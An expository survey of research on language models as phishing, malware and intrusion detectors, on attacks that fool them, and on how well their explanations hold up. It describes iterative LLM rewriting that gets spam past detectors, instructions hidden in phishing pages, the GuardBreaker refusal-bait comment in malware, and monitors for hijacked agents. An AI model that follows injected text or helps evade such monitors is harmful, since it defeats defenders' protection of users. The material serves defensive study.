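*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, first posted in August 2025 and later revised) tested ten phishing detectors, five from researchers and five from industry. Nine did worse on messages generated by language models than on those written by people. The two groups of messages came from different collections, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

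Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. It used 1,600 phishing messages that language models had rewritten in several ways. One method mainly replaced words with synonyms, while another rewrote the text freely but kept names and other key details. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficients of four detectors, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
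|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Free rewriting hurt the three strongest detectors and made ScamLLM useless, but SpamAssassin, a long-established spam filter, improved. The freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed contained fewer explicit requests for logins or personal details than the ones they caught. Chen and colleagues describe this only as a correlation.

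These rewrites were not aimed at any particular detector, and neither were those in a December 2025 test by Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails once, in more professional language. The new versions evaded GPT-4o 4.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 12.7% and Grok-3 never. Grok-3 also wrongly flagged 24% of legitimate English emails in another of their tests, which makes its perfect result less impressive. Still, a single careful rewrite did little to weaken detection by any of the three models. The earlier *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported a high error rate for language models on adversarial scam messages.

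Attackers succeed much more often when they can try again. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models to rewrite spam, check whether the detector still flagged it, and revise it for up to eight rounds. Another model checked that the meaning had stayed similar. The table gives the share of initially detected text-message spam that got past the detector after each kind of attack.

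| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kinds of rewriting, no feedback | 1.0% | 0% |
| Instructions to the detector, added to the message | 0% | 38.1% |
| Rewriting, with feedback on success or failure | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| Rewriting, with an analysis of each failure | 51.5% | 63.5% |

With feedback, the attacker got about half of the messages past GPT-4o. A test with only the first attack would have made both models look almost perfectly secure.

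Those success rates probably overstate how often working spam would evade detection. The rewriting models often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, and some of the rewrites that fooled Llama 3 kept only fragments of the original. A message without a link may not be much of a threat, so classifying it as legitimate may be correct. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put the details back, but they don't report whether the messages would still evade detection.

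The study also tested three defences. Checking for unnatural text missed more than 90% of the spam rewritten by the strongest attack, because the new text read naturally. Asking a language model whether somebody had tampered with the message missed at least 95%. Paraphrasing each message before judging it stopped 16% to 25%.

### Instructions hidden in the input

The attacks described so far would work in some form against any detector, but language models are also open to prompt injection. A prompted classifier receives the attacker's text as the same kind of tokens as its operator's instructions, so a phishing page can include instructions to the classifier. Boosted trees that receive a packet's length as a number don't have this weakness, because the number can't act as an instruction.

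*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, February 2026) tested whether four models from 2025 could still detect phishing when attackers adapted. Each model received a page's address, code and screenshot, and had to decide whether the page was phishing. Much of a page's code never appears on screen, so an attacker can place text there that the model reads and the victim doesn't see. Some of the added text gave a false, innocent explanation for the page. Other text was meant to change how the model judged the page, make it refuse to answer, break the format of its answer or waste its computing time.

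They added such text to 25 real phishing sites, which all four models had previously identified correctly, and produced 225 altered pages. An attack counted as successful if the model returned anything other than a valid verdict of phishing. The full defence combined three measures:

- The prompt marked the page's content as untrusted data, with boundaries that an attacker could not predict.
- The system looked up the real web addresses of the brand that the page claimed to represent.
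- Software checked that the answer had the required format.

The last two columns show how often the models wrongly flagged 250 legitimate websites.

| Model | Attack success, simple prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, full defence | False positives, simple prompt | False positives, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
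| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence clearly helped GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, since attacks succeeded less often and false alarms did not increase. Gemma also improved, but partly by flagging more sites in general, including a quarter of the legitimate ones. Llama 4 still failed on almost half of the altered pages.

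GPT-5 did even better on 2,000 artificial pages that imitated famous brands. Attacks succeeded on 39.9% of them with the simple prompt and only 0.3% with the full defence. Koide and colleagues gave those pages random web addresses, which made them easy to recognise and may be why the rate on real sites was much higher. These results don't measure security against an adaptive attacker, because the added texts were the same with and without the defence. An attacker who had studied the defence might have written more effective ones.

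Adding instructions aimed at the detector can also backfire on the attacker. Hasan and colleagues inserted six kinds of instruction into their 189 rewritten emails. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the rewritten emails but only 2.9% of the versions with instructions, and GPT-4o's miss rate fell from 4.2% to 1.1%. This is probably because legitimate emails rarely contain instructions for a spam filter, so a clumsy one is good evidence of an attack.

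### Attacks on the scanner in real malware

Real attackers have begun to use the same idea. In 2026 the security company ESET described a technique it calls GuardBreaker, which it found in a script used against a target in Ukraine. ESET attributes the script to UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia. The script downloads a program that installs further malware. It also contains a comment on a subject that AI models normally refuse to discuss. The comment has no effect when the script runs, and the attackers apparently added it so that an AI scanner would stop before it reached the harmful code.

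ESET does not report whether the trick worked on any scanner. It also describes similar attempts in software packages, including false instructions to the scanner and long filler text meant to use up the space in a model's prompt.

The damage from such a trick depends largely on how the system handles a missing answer. If it treats a refusal as a clean result, the attacker only has to stop the model from answering, which may be easier than getting it to classify the code as safe. ESET advises that missing output should trigger further checks, and that no single model should be able to declare code safe on its own. Under that rule, GuardBreaker would draw attention to the script. The extra checks add work, and an attacker could overload the analysts by sending many files that cause refusals.

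### Making attacks harder

Supporters of language models argue that developers can teach models to keep instructions and data apart. GPT-4o resisted nearly all the added instructions in the spam tests, while Llama 3 often followed them. Sultana and colleagues credit OpenAI's training, which ranks the operator's instructions above anything in the user's text. This training doesn't stop ordinary rewriting, which fooled GPT-4o about half the time, and it may not stop a false explanation, which a model can accept as evidence without following any instruction. A fine-tuned model with a classification head avoids some of the problem because it can only output probabilities and so can't refuse or change its format, but an attacker can still choose words that lower its score.

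Another response is to combine detectors that work differently. Chen and colleagues found that SecureNet caught only 7.4% of phishing messages generated by a DeepSeek model, while XGBoost caught 87.8%. If their misses were independent, a system that flagged any message caught by either detector would miss 0.926 × 0.122, or about 11%, of the phishing messages. It would also raise both detectors' false alarms, and XGBoost probably raised many, since its correlation coefficient on those messages was only 0.20.

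It is also optimistic to assume that two detectors will fail independently when an attacker is trying to fool both. Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier and a detector together, and most of the spam that Sultana and colleagues rewrote to fool one model also fooled a classifier that wasn't used in the rewriting. A second detector helps more if it uses information the attacker can't change, such as a list of a brand's real web addresses or a protected meter. Adding more models that read the same three forged values would not help.

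A detector can be useful without stopping every attack if it makes attacks expensive enough, but how well this works depends on the attack. The strongest spam attack cost about 7 cents per message on GPT-4o, or roughly 14 cents for each text message that got through. That cost is negligible for a spammer who sends one successful message to a million people, but it could matter to one who needs a different message for every recipient. An operator can also limit how often outsiders see the detector's verdicts, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from failures, though this helps less if they can practise on another model and reuse what works.

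Forging a power grid's readings is hard because the attacker needs details of the network and control of several meters, and each protected meter removes some of the attacker's options. In phishing, a detector can focus on what the attacker can't easily give up, such as the link or the request for a password. An attacker who has to remove the link to evade detection loses most of the message's value.

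## Whether the explanations are accurate and useful

Even if a detector resists attackers, somebody still has to act on its alarms. Researchers who want language models to detect attacks and those who want them only to explain other detectors' alerts both expect written explanations to help with this. An explanation has four separate qualities:

- It is true of the data if its facts match the input.
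- It is faithful if it names what actually determined the decision.
- It is understandable if its reader can follow it.
- It is useful if it helps the reader choose a better action.

In the earlier frozen tank example, the level stays at 500 mm although the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off. A model might raise an alarm only because the same number appears eleven times. The table compares four explanations such a model might give.

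| Explanation | True | Faithful | Understandable | Useful to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve was open, but the level did not rise | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, it points to the valve and the sensor |
| All eleven readings are identical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely, since a tank at rest looks the same |
| The outlet pump was on, so the level should have fallen | No | No | Yes | No, it sends somebody to the wrong machine |
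| A list of how much each token changed the model's score | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An engineer would probably give the explanation in the first row, and it could lead to the right repair. But it would also encourage the engineer to trust the model with other tanks, where the model would raise an alarm whenever a tank sat still with its valve shut. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help with one alarm and still mislead the engineer about how the detector will behave next time.

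Even a true and faithful explanation may not help the operator decide what to do, because a flat tank-level reading can come from forged data, a broken sensor or a valve that never opened. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed 15 practitioners at eight organisations about what makes a good report on a security alert. The criteria included accurate facts with stated assumptions, the role of the affected equipment at the site, concrete next actions in order of priority, and a level of detail that suits the reader. A useful report on the tank might recommend checking the flow meter on the inlet pipe before shutting anything down.

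### Testing faithfulness by removing evidence

A model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. For example, Kong and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to give its label before its rationale. A language model produces its tokens in order, so the written rationale can't have influenced the label. The same internal computation may have produced both, or the model may just write a plausible reason for whatever label it has given.

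Researchers can test this by changing the input. Let ŷ(x) be the label for an input x, and let E be the parts of x that the explanation cites. A sufficiency test keeps only the cited parts, and the label should stay the same:

ŷ(E) = ŷ(x).

A necessity test removes the cited parts and keeps everything else, and the label should change:

ŷ(x without E) ≠ ŷ(x).

If a model cites an open valve as its reason for an alarm, software can test that explanation by deleting the valve's status from every line of the input. If the model still outputs "attack", the valve's status wasn't necessary for that verdict.

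Neither test is conclusive. If a verdict rests on two pieces of evidence and either is enough on its own, removing one does not change the verdict. Deleting a field also produces a record unlike any real one, and the model may flag it just because it is incomplete.

### The Modbus audit

Kong and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-4o's verdicts about Modbus packets. After GPT-4o labelled a packet, they prompted it again with the same six tokens and the label, which it could not change. It had to copy out the tokens that supported the label and propose one change that would reverse the label, such as replacing function code 129 with function code 3, an ordinary read command.

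| Test | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Keep only the cited tokens: the label stays the same | 95.64% |
| Remove the cited tokens from a "critical" packet: the label changes | 95.27% |
| Remove the cited tokens from a "normal" packet: the label changes | 44.19% |
| Make the one change that GPT-4o proposed: the label changes | 23.43% |

This is good evidence that the cited tokens mattered to the "critical" verdicts. The lower figure for "normal" verdicts is not surprising, because a packet is normal when nothing in it is suspicious, so the verdict may not depend on any particular token. Some verdicts may also have changed to "critical" because the shortened record looked malformed, which counts as a sign of attack under the prompt.

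The test is also easier than it looks because each packet has only six tokens, so an explanation that cites three has cited half the input. GPT-4o's stated confidence fell by about 0.08 when the researchers removed one cited token and by 0.20 when they removed three. Kong and colleagues report no comparison with removing the same number of tokens at random, so it is unclear how much of the drop depended on which tokens GPT-4o cited.

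The prompt also specifies which features are suspicious, so the audit partly confirms that GPT-4o follows its instructions. This is still useful because an analyst can see which of the engineers' principles led to an alarm.

The proposed changes were much less reliable. Some had to fail, since no single change is enough to alter the verdict on a packet with two strong warning signs. But 77% failed, so GPT-4o is poor at identifying what would have altered its own verdict. Software could fix much of this by trying each proposed change and showing the analyst only those that work.

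None of these tests uses the true label. Suppose an engineer changes a valve setting during maintenance, and GPT-4o labels the command critical, citing the fact that the command writes a value. If software keeps only the write token, the label stays critical, and if it removes that token, the label becomes normal. The explanation passes both tests even though the alarm is false. The six tokens also leave out the tank level, so GPT-4o could label a forged level normal and explain that label faithfully. Kong and colleagues describe the records as audit signals, not as full explanations for people.

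### Removing the code that a model blames

An outside judge can help test whether an explanation is true. PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows, and attackers often use it to run malicious code in memory without saving a file. *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models* (Wang, Topolovec and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 200 harmless and 196 malicious scripts. The models had to label each script, mark the lines responsible for any malicious behaviour, and explain them.

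Software then deleted the marked lines and sent the rest of each script to VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from more than 70 security companies. On average, 40.3% of the companies' scanners had flagged the original malicious scripts.

| Model | Labelling accuracy | Fall in share of scanners flagging | Scripts no scanner flagged afterwards | Lines deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.6% | 27.6 points | 26.2% | 29.4% |
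| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 26.2 points | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 91.2% | 25.0 points | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 90.2% | 25.8 points | 15.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% | 23.3 points | 15.1% | 15.9% |

The models evidently found much of the code that triggers the scanners, but at least one scanner still flagged about three quarters or more of the shortened scripts. Llama did best relative to the amount of code it marked. When the researchers used only the lines it marked with high confidence, there were half as many, and removing them still lowered the scanners' score by 23.5 points. An analyst short of time might prefer this smaller set, although no scanner flagged the shortened script in only 7.7% of cases.

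The size of the fall in detections is hard to interpret without comparing it to the effect of deleting random lines. Any edit changes a file's digital fingerprint, so a scanner that recognises known files might stop flagging a script after a harmless deletion. The test also doesn't measure faithfulness, because the researchers rescanned the scripts with VirusTotal, not with the models that had flagged the deleted code.

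In another version, the prompt included the features that had mattered most to a separate machine-learning detector. Four of the five models then did slightly worse at finding the malicious code. That detector had judged the events a script triggers when it runs, while the models were reading code, so the result may be only weak evidence against giving a model another detector's reasons. A model that explains an alarm using the features of the detector that raised it would not face this mismatch.

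Wang and colleagues checked the written explanations less rigorously. They compared them with VirusTotal's descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and every model averaged between 82% and 85%. An explanation with one wrong fact could easily score just as high, and no experts read the explanations. The researchers acknowledge both limitations.

### Writing an explanation and judging one

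Sensor readings are harder to explain than scripts because the model first has to find what is wrong in a series of numbers. On SHAD, the collection of cloud-storage recordings, models usually couldn't locate the anomaly even when told there was one. Having a model check explanations before an analyst sees them might help.

*TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 artificial time series, each with a question about a feature such as a spike or a change in average or variability. In separate tasks, the models wrote their own explanations, chose the best of three prepared explanations, and graded the prepared explanations one at a time. Of the three prepared explanations, one was correct, one had wrong numbers and one was simply wrong.

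| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Chose the correct one of three | Graded one explanation correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge explanations much more reliably than they write them. However, guessing scores 33% in both judging tasks and almost nothing in writing. If a model knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy a is k + (1 − k)/3, so

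k = (3a − 1)/2.

For Qwen, k is 76% for choosing and 58% for grading, both well above its 38% for writing. For Claude 3 Haiku, k is about 12% for choosing and 3% for grading, both below its 31% for writing. After this correction, four of the six models still did better at both judging tasks than at writing, so the finding holds for most models, but the advantage is smaller than it appears in the table.

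The writing scores may also partly reflect how the answers were structured. On questions about a change in average, Qwen was right 88% of the time, and no other model was right more than 8% of the time. The researchers attribute such differences to how well an answer's structure fitted the grading rules. One person graded all the written explanations. The faulty explanations were generated with fixed rules, such as shifting the time of an event, and may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

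An operator could still use a model like Qwen to screen explanations. The model would misjudge more than a quarter of explanations like those in the test set, so analysts should not treat its approval as proof.

### What analysts ask language models to do

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) decide which security alerts to investigate. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% concerned computer commands, and many of these simply asked what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns.

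The analysts mostly used GPT-4 to understand evidence rather than to reach a verdict. The model is well suited to this because it can explain a command without having to guess why another detector raised an alarm. The explanation only has to be correct about the command, and the analyst can often check it in documentation or by running the command in a safe environment.

These figures are better evidence of demand for GPT-4's answers than of their quality, which Singh and colleagues did not grade. The analysts were volunteers, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. The setup also discouraged requests for verdicts, since GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. In *AI cybersecurity study*, the Australian research agency CSIRO announces a follow-up that will cover two years and compare the logs with analysts' own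 accounts.

Summaries of whole incidents are riskier than explanations of single commands. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and a model wrote together could save effort and were easier to read.

### High ratings beside poor detection

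Experts can rate explanations highly even when the system is a poor detector. *Interpretable Online Log Analysis Using Large Language Models with Prompt Strategies* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) presents LogPrompt, which had a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 label entries in computer logs and give reasons. Six engineers, each with more than ten years of experience, rated its explanations of normal and abnormal entries at an average of 4.30 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.54 for readability.

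On the same two collections of supercomputer logs, LogPrompt's best F1 scores for detecting abnormal sessions were only 0.384 and 0.450. Its precision was 25% and 29%, so about three of every four alarms were false. It still did better than three conventional detectors trained on 4,000 log entries.

The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues left every wrong verdict out of the ratings. The engineers never saw an explanation for a false alarm, although most of the alarms an operator received would be false. One engineer said that explanations would help people decide sooner whether an alarm was credible. That may be true, but the test could not show it because it excluded false alarms.

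The rated explanations also came from a simpler prompt than the one that produced the best detection scores. On single types of log entry, which are closer to what the engineers rated, the simpler prompt's F1 scores were 0.183 and 0.096.

Some explanations were true and readable but useless. For example, LogPrompt explained the log fragment "sym 33" as an object named "sym 33". Liu and colleagues attributed 46% of the poorly rated examples to a lack of domain knowledge and 41% to log entries with too little meaning to interpret, such as strings of register values.

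### Agents that dismiss attacks

An analyst who can question a model's explanation for an alarm may never read its explanation for dismissing an alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested triage on their own benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, which contains 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to attacks. For each alert, an agent built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, could search the network's logs before either passing the alert to an analyst or dismissing it, with a written justification.

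The researchers compared five common agent designs. The simplest, which ran up to three searches before deciding, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst dismissed 70.2%.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One design, which chose each search after seeing the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when all its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did return records. An explanation such as "I found no related activity" can be true, faithful and easy to understand but still be a bad reason to dismiss an alert, because the agent may have searched for the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

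Having the agent review its own decisions made them less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. In another, it corrected 25 and introduced 132 errors. The agent was rereading its own investigation, often without any new evidence, whereas the models in TSQueryBench checked prepared explanations directly against the data.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work between several agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision. Another challenges that decision without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a judge decides or orders more searches. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough search. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

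The improvement is large, but AIDA's design came from studying failures on these same 1,247 alerts. The attacks were also easy to pick out, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that flagged every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed 2.2% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. That program would be unsafe elsewhere, since ordinary visitors also cause web-server errors, but its success here means AIDA's score isn't good evidence that its investigations would work on more varied attacks.

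### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations can make decisions worse even if they are usually right. Suppose a detector flags 40 attacks and 38 harmless inputs. Without explanations, an analyst confirms 36 of the attacks and 10 of the false alarms, so 64 of the 78 decisions are correct. With fluent explanations for every alarm, the analyst confirms 39 attacks but also 25 false alarms, so only 52 decisions are correct. A test that used only real attacks would show an improvement, from 36 confirmed attacks to 39.

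Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in or manage security operations at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. False alarms are the usual complaint in security operations, but the interviewees feared that people who relied too heavily on models would miss attacks.

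In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared explanation styles in a controlled experiment. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each style, after receiving a recommendation from an AI system. Participants rated their own workload on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload | Changed first decision |
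|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Reasons in plain language | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

Language models most easily produce plain-language reasons, and these led to the fastest decisions but not the best ones. Rajhans reports that people read them quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, and that novices tended to trust them too much. Participants did better when they could see what would change the verdict, but GPT-4o predicted such changes badly in the Modbus audit. The experiment generated its recommendations from a fixed template, so its what-if statements were probably more dependable than GPT-4o's.

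The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether any style of explanation is better than none. Rajhans doesn't report how often participants followed wrong recommendations, which would be the most direct measure of over-trust. The trust scores are also hard to use, because the scale measures how much people trust a system, not whether that trust is deserved. Each style was tested on only 96 decisions, so the six-point gap between plain reasons and the confidence display is a difference of about six decisions.

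Commercial evidence is more favourable but less informative. IT Brief UK reports that in a benchmark promoted by Dropzone AI, which sells AI tools for investigating alerts, analysts who used AI finished two test investigations 45% and 61% faster. The benchmark tested AI assistance as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of explanations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications, recommends that studies of generative tools use human participants to measure invented facts and changes in investigation time.

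### When explaining is the better use

When readers can check an explanation faster than they can work out the answer alone, a language model is more useful for explaining than for detecting. This is often true of commands and scripts. It can also be true of alerts if ordinary software supplies the facts, as it did for network flows. If the explanation should give the detector's reasons, the prompt must also include them.

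The prompt should also avoid assuming whether the input was manipulated, because a well-written explanation makes a false alarm harder to dismiss. The risk is greatest when analysts are inexperienced and short of time, and when they don't know the normal range of the numerical data. An attacker who can write part of the input may also supply an innocent explanation that the model repeats.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) describes one way to reduce over-reliance. In its user study, analysts see evidence for and against each type of attack, but no recommendation. Another option is to delay the recommendation until the analyst has made a first judgement, but this can lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice.

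For the frozen tank, a display like the one in *ContextBuddy* could list the open valve and flat level as evidence of a problem, with a note that either a stuck sensor or forged data could produce these readings. The operator would then have to check the flow meter before deciding. This takes longer than accepting a verdict, so it makes most sense where a wrong decision could do serious harm, such as shutting down a plant unnecessarily or ignoring a tank that is about to overflow.

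## Whether test scores predict performance in real monitoring

A published test score can be a poor guide to how likely an alarm is to be right, which is what an analyst needs to know. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), Sommer and Paxson identified the main problem in 2010. They argued that machine learning assumes a closed world, in which new data resemble the training data, but real network traffic is too varied to fit that assumption.

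*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) described ten common pitfalls and found them widespread, even in papers at leading conferences. The full list, as given in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), includes neglecting the base rate, letting information from the test data into training, and testing only in the laboratory.

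### From recall to precision

Let π be the base rate of attacks, R the recall and F the false positive rate. True alarms then make up a share πR of all inputs, and false alarms a share (1 − π)F. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a site records a million events a day, 100 of which belong to attacks. Its detector has a recall of 96%, about what Kong and colleagues reported for GPT-4o on one collection, and an assumed false positive rate of 1%. The detector would catch 96 of the attack events and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Just under 1% of its 10,095 alarms would be real. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours to review a day's alarms.

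Half the alarms are real when πR = (1 − π)F, so the false positive rate would have to be

F = πR / (1 − π) = 0.000096,

or about one false alarm per 10,400 harmless events. This is roughly a hundredth of the assumed rate.

A test set with many attacks hides the problem. The table shows one detector, with fixed recall and false positive rate, on data with different shares of attacks.

| Share of attacks | Precision | F1 |
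|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 0.975 |
| 20% | 96.0% | 0.960 |
| 1% | 49.2% | 0.651 |
| 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.161 |
| 0.01% | 0.95% | 0.019 |

AUC would be the same in every row because it does not depend on the base rate. Small test sets also cannot confirm a very low false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Researchers would need about 31,000 harmless inputs without a single false alarm to show that a detector meets the one-in-10,400 standard.

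### How rare attacks are

The base rate of 0.01% in the example is realistic for some sites. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. Other software had already selected these alerts from a much larger number of events. Ndichu and colleagues note that the figure comes from a single large organisation.

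The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. Another 27% of those alerts were for attempts that compromised nothing, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. If an operator wants an alert for every attempt, the base rate is about 27% and the detector in the example would have a precision of 97%, but an operator who cares only about successful break-ins would find the same detector almost useless.

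Language models sometimes reach very low false positive rates. On the easiest family of computer logs that Sun and colleagues tested, nine models averaged 0.008%, slightly lower than the example requires. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) describes SHIELD, a detector aided by a language model. SHIELD's precision was above 0.95 on logs where two earlier detectors scored below 0.1.

But a low false positive rate on one set of logs doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. On a harder family of logs, the nine models Sun and colleagues tested averaged 0.128%. At that rate, the million-event site would get about 1,280 false alarms a day, and only 7% of its alarms would be real. For one type of machine, GPT-4.1's false positive rate rose from 0.02% on the easier recordings to 0.543% on the harder ones.

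### Rare attacks, new tools and a second benchmark

The most direct study of these problems is *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026). It examined detectors that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and judge whether an injected instruction has taken control of the agent. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki first checked 11 earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

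Several detectors were trained on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of agent records, and each threshold was set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that needs no training, was also tested. It prompts a language model to decide whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It receives the tool names and arguments but not the text the tools return, so it never receives the injected instruction.

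The last column gives results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Detector | AUC, AgentDrift | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks | AUC, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.473 |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.513 |
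| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | At least 77% | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.934 |

About half of the AgentDrift test sessions were attacks, and the logistic regression had a precision of 80% on this test set. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector would raise 12 false alarms for each correct one. At that rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

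Abbasi and colleagues then tested the effect of new tools by hiding tool names from the trained detectors. With every name hidden, the recurrent network's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The network had a special input for unknown tools, but no training example had used it. A simpler logistic regression that ignored tool names kept an AUC of 0.830, and it overtook the recurrent network when roughly half of the tool calls involved hidden names.

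This failure is easy to fix. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names in training with the "unknown" input, the network's false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% no matter how many names they hid, though its AUC still fell to 0.794.

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. AlignmentCheck, a prompted model that judges whether an action fits the user's request, worked on both collections, which is good evidence for that approach.

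AlignmentCheck's alarms may still be too unreliable to use. If 2% of AgentDojo sessions contained attacks, about 10% of its alarms would be correct with Llama and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo but 31.3% on AgentDrift, so an operator could not have predicted one rate from the other. The AgentDojo rate is based on only 392 harmless sessions. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may look better than they would elsewhere.

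### Tests that are easier than the job

Detectors can fail on new data because their original test was too easy. Random splitting can put near-copies of the same record in both the training and test data. Abbasi and colleagues cite MCPShield, a 2026 study of attacks on AI agents, in which a detector that used tool names and other metadata had an AUC of 0.898 with a random split. Its AUC fell to 0.640 when the training and test data came from different tasks, because it had learned which tools went with which tasks.

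Overlap between training and test data does not always inflate a score, however. In AgentDrift, 99.3% of the test records shared an invented user and employer with the training records. Abbasi and colleagues split the data so that no identity appeared in both sets and found no clear drop in any detector's AUC, so their detectors evidently did not depend on the identity shortcut that Pinjari and Saint-Germain had found in the same collection.

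Time creates a similar problem in sensor data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, used 449,919 readings from SWaT, the water treatment plant, 12% of them from attacks. For most of their detectors, they pooled the readings and randomly assigned 70% to training. The readings are one second apart, and a tank hardly changes in a second. With this split, about 91% (1 − 0.3²) of test readings have an immediate neighbour in the training data.

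The detectors trained only on normal readings, so a normal test reading usually has a near-duplicate in the training data, while an attack reading usually has none. A detector could therefore separate them partly by memorizing particular moments, which would not help it on later readings. Ozbek and colleagues kept the readings in time order for one detector, a recurrent network, and describe that test as stricter.

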